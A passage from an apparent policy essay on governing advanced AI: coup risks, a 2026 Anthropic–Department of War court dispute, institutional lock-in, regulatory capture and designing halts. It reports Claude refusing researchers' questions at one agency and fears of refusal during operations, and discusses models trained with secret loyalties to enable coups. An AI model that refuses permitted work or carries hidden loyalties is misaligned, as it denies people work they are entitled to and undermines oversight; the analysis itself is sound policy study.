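This danger is part of h, the chance that an institution spoils the result even though the system is aligned. The institution does more good than harm only if:

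h < (1 − p)q / p

With q at 0.5, h can be as high as 33% if p is 0.6, but only about 6% if p is 0.9.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) explains how AI could make a coup easier by replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part. A leader could openly deploy systems loyal to him personally, or staff at a company could train a secret loyalty into models that an army later uses. A small group could also keep sole access to an AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and designing weapons.

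The last of these is particularly relevant to safety institutions, because putting all advanced AI into one secure project would create that kind of exclusive access. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, outsiders to check models for hidden loyalties, and several independent bodies to have access to the strongest capabilities. But wider access makes theft and misuse more likely. A legislature could reduce this conflict by letting its staff use and inspect a government's AI on secure computers without holding copies.

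### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over who sets the limits on military AI. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the department already used Claude extensively, including for intelligence analysis. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

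Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its timeline from a court opinion. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused. On March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

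Common Dreams quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions". Anthropic said it agreed that such decisions belong to the military, and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use.

Two courts then reached different results under different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

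The appeals court did not require the government to show hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that the Department of War feared people would die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

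The department had reason to worry that a company that shapes how military AI behaves could hold power that no voter gave it. This is a milder form of the danger posed by secret loyalties. But a promise to use AI only lawfully protects people no better than the law does, and lawmakers wrote much of that law when mass surveillance needed a large staff. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. If the government could also license or halt training, a company that refused its demands might not survive. Limits that Congress debated in public and that bound both sides would be better than leaving the decision to either.

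Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on November 18 the government asked the full appeals court not to reconsider the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will reconsider it, because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

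### Institutions that never end

Human institutions change partly because people die, new leaders have different aims, new staff misread old rules, and subjects rebel. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove these causes of change and keep an institution's aims fixed for millions of years or longer.

An institution could store a detailed description of its aims in digital form, perhaps as AI systems that understand them. It could keep many copies and use the majority to correct any that became corrupted. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption between checks, a majority will be corrupt about 0.03% of the time with three copies and about 0.001% with five. If a new situation made the aims ambiguous, the institution could consult an unaltered copy of the original system. AI staff who shared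 those aims would carry them out without retiring or losing interest. If the institution also had far more economic and military power than anyone else, no rebel or rival could overthrow it.

A stable institution could protect minority rights or keep existential risk low for longer than any constitution has lasted. It could also preserve a tyranny or a well-meant mistake. If people in 1700 had made their moral views permanent, many would have made support for slavery permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that such stability is feasible, and a society could choose to keep its institutions open to change.

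A halt could also become permanent without anyone planning it. Bostrom compares deciding to launch with getting into cold water, which a swimmer keeps putting off. Or the people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, so each new group would have its own reasons to wait another few decades. Competition would normally end such a delay, but a treaty that everyone obeyed would remove the competition.

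### Rules that protect companies or give false comfort

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule each year costs 300 million customers $2 each and gives three companies $200 million each. Few customers would spend a day fighting over $2, but each company would spend millions on lobbying.

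Rules can also protect large companies from competition because compliance has fixed costs. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with a turnover of $50 billion spends 0.04% of it, while a startup with a turnover of $50 million spends 40%. A legislature can exempt small companies, but an exemption based on revenue could miss a small laboratory with a dangerous system. An exemption based on capability would be safer, but capability is harder to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic may be sincere in calling for regulation and still favour rules that their competitors cannot afford.

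Even a respected regulator can give false comfort. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and agreed to leave new flight-control software out of the pilots' manual. That software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. The regulator's approval had reassured airlines and passengers without showing that the software was safe. But regulators also grounded the aircraft worldwide and could require repairs, which is a good reason to improve regulators rather than abolish them.

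Bostrom worries that a badly designed pause could lead companies to focus on paperwork instead of reducing danger. A pause that came too early could also seem pointless and make people less willing to accept a later one.

### Many modest defences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI will spread slowly, like other technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they propose resilience instead of central control. They would strengthen whatever people might use AI to attack. Software companies could use AI to find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them, and laboratories could screen orders for dangerous DNA. Governments could require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and encourage competition.

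Narayanan and Kapoor object that restricting advanced AI to a few companies makes society more fragile. If thousands of hospitals and banks depend on one model, a single flaw could harm them all, and the company that owns the model gains great power. Modest defences give nobody that much power and can work without a treaty, and many of them are useful even to people who think superintelligence is decades away.

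But resilience works only if people survive the failure and can recover. If a superintelligence permanently ended human control, people could not restore that control the way a bank restores its records after a cyberattack. If each serious incident has a 1% chance of being permanent, the chance that at least one of 100 incidents is permanent is 63% (1 − 0.99^100). Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reject that 1%, because they doubt that highly intelligent systems would gain so much power before people noticed and responded.

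A government can improve its computer security before settling this disagreement. The two approaches conflict mainly over whether to publish powerful models openly, which promotes competition but is irreversible. Central control is easiest to justify for irreversible steps like this, while modest defences are better suited to the much larger number of harms that people can repair.

### Designs that limit the costs

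One way to prevent a monopoly is to let a body stop AI projects but forbid it to build advanced AI itself, beyond what it needs for inspection. The same rules should apply to military projects. Bostrom warns that exempting national security from a pause would push AI development into the armed forces, with less democratic oversight and a greater danger of coups.

Dividing powers also reduces mistakes, but the effect depends on the details. Suppose three bodies, whose errors are independent, each recognise a dangerous system 90% of the time and wrongly condemn a safe one 10% of the time.

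| Who must agree to a halt | Dangerous systems halted | Safe systems halted |
|---|---|---|
| Any one body | 99.9% | 27.1% |
| Any two bodies | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three bodies | 72.9% | 0.1% |

A law could let any one of several officials impose a halt of a few weeks, but require two of them to extend it. This would allow a fast response to danger without letting one official stop a useful technology for years.

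Expiry dates make officials justify a halt again instead of leaving it in force by default. They are not enough by themselves, because legislatures often renew emergency powers. Congress gave the Section 702 surveillance programme an expiry date in 2008, then extended it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Political deadlock could also let a halt expire while the system was still unsafe. When a halt expires, the system should therefore go back to inspection and restricted use rather than lose all safeguards.

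Courts need to review a halt quickly, and officials must face consequences for breaking the rules. The appeals court ruled more than six months after the Department of War's exclusion of Anthropic began. It found that the department had not followed mandatory procedures beforehand, but treated this as a harmless error. A law could instead cancel any halt that a court has not confirmed within 30 days, and the court could hear evidence in secret where necessary.

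All these limits work only if somebody can enforce them. The Roman Republic appointed dictators for up to six months to deal with emergencies, and for about three centuries they gave up their powers on time. In 82 BC Sulla took the office with no time limit, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. Both men had armies that nobody else in Rome could defeat.
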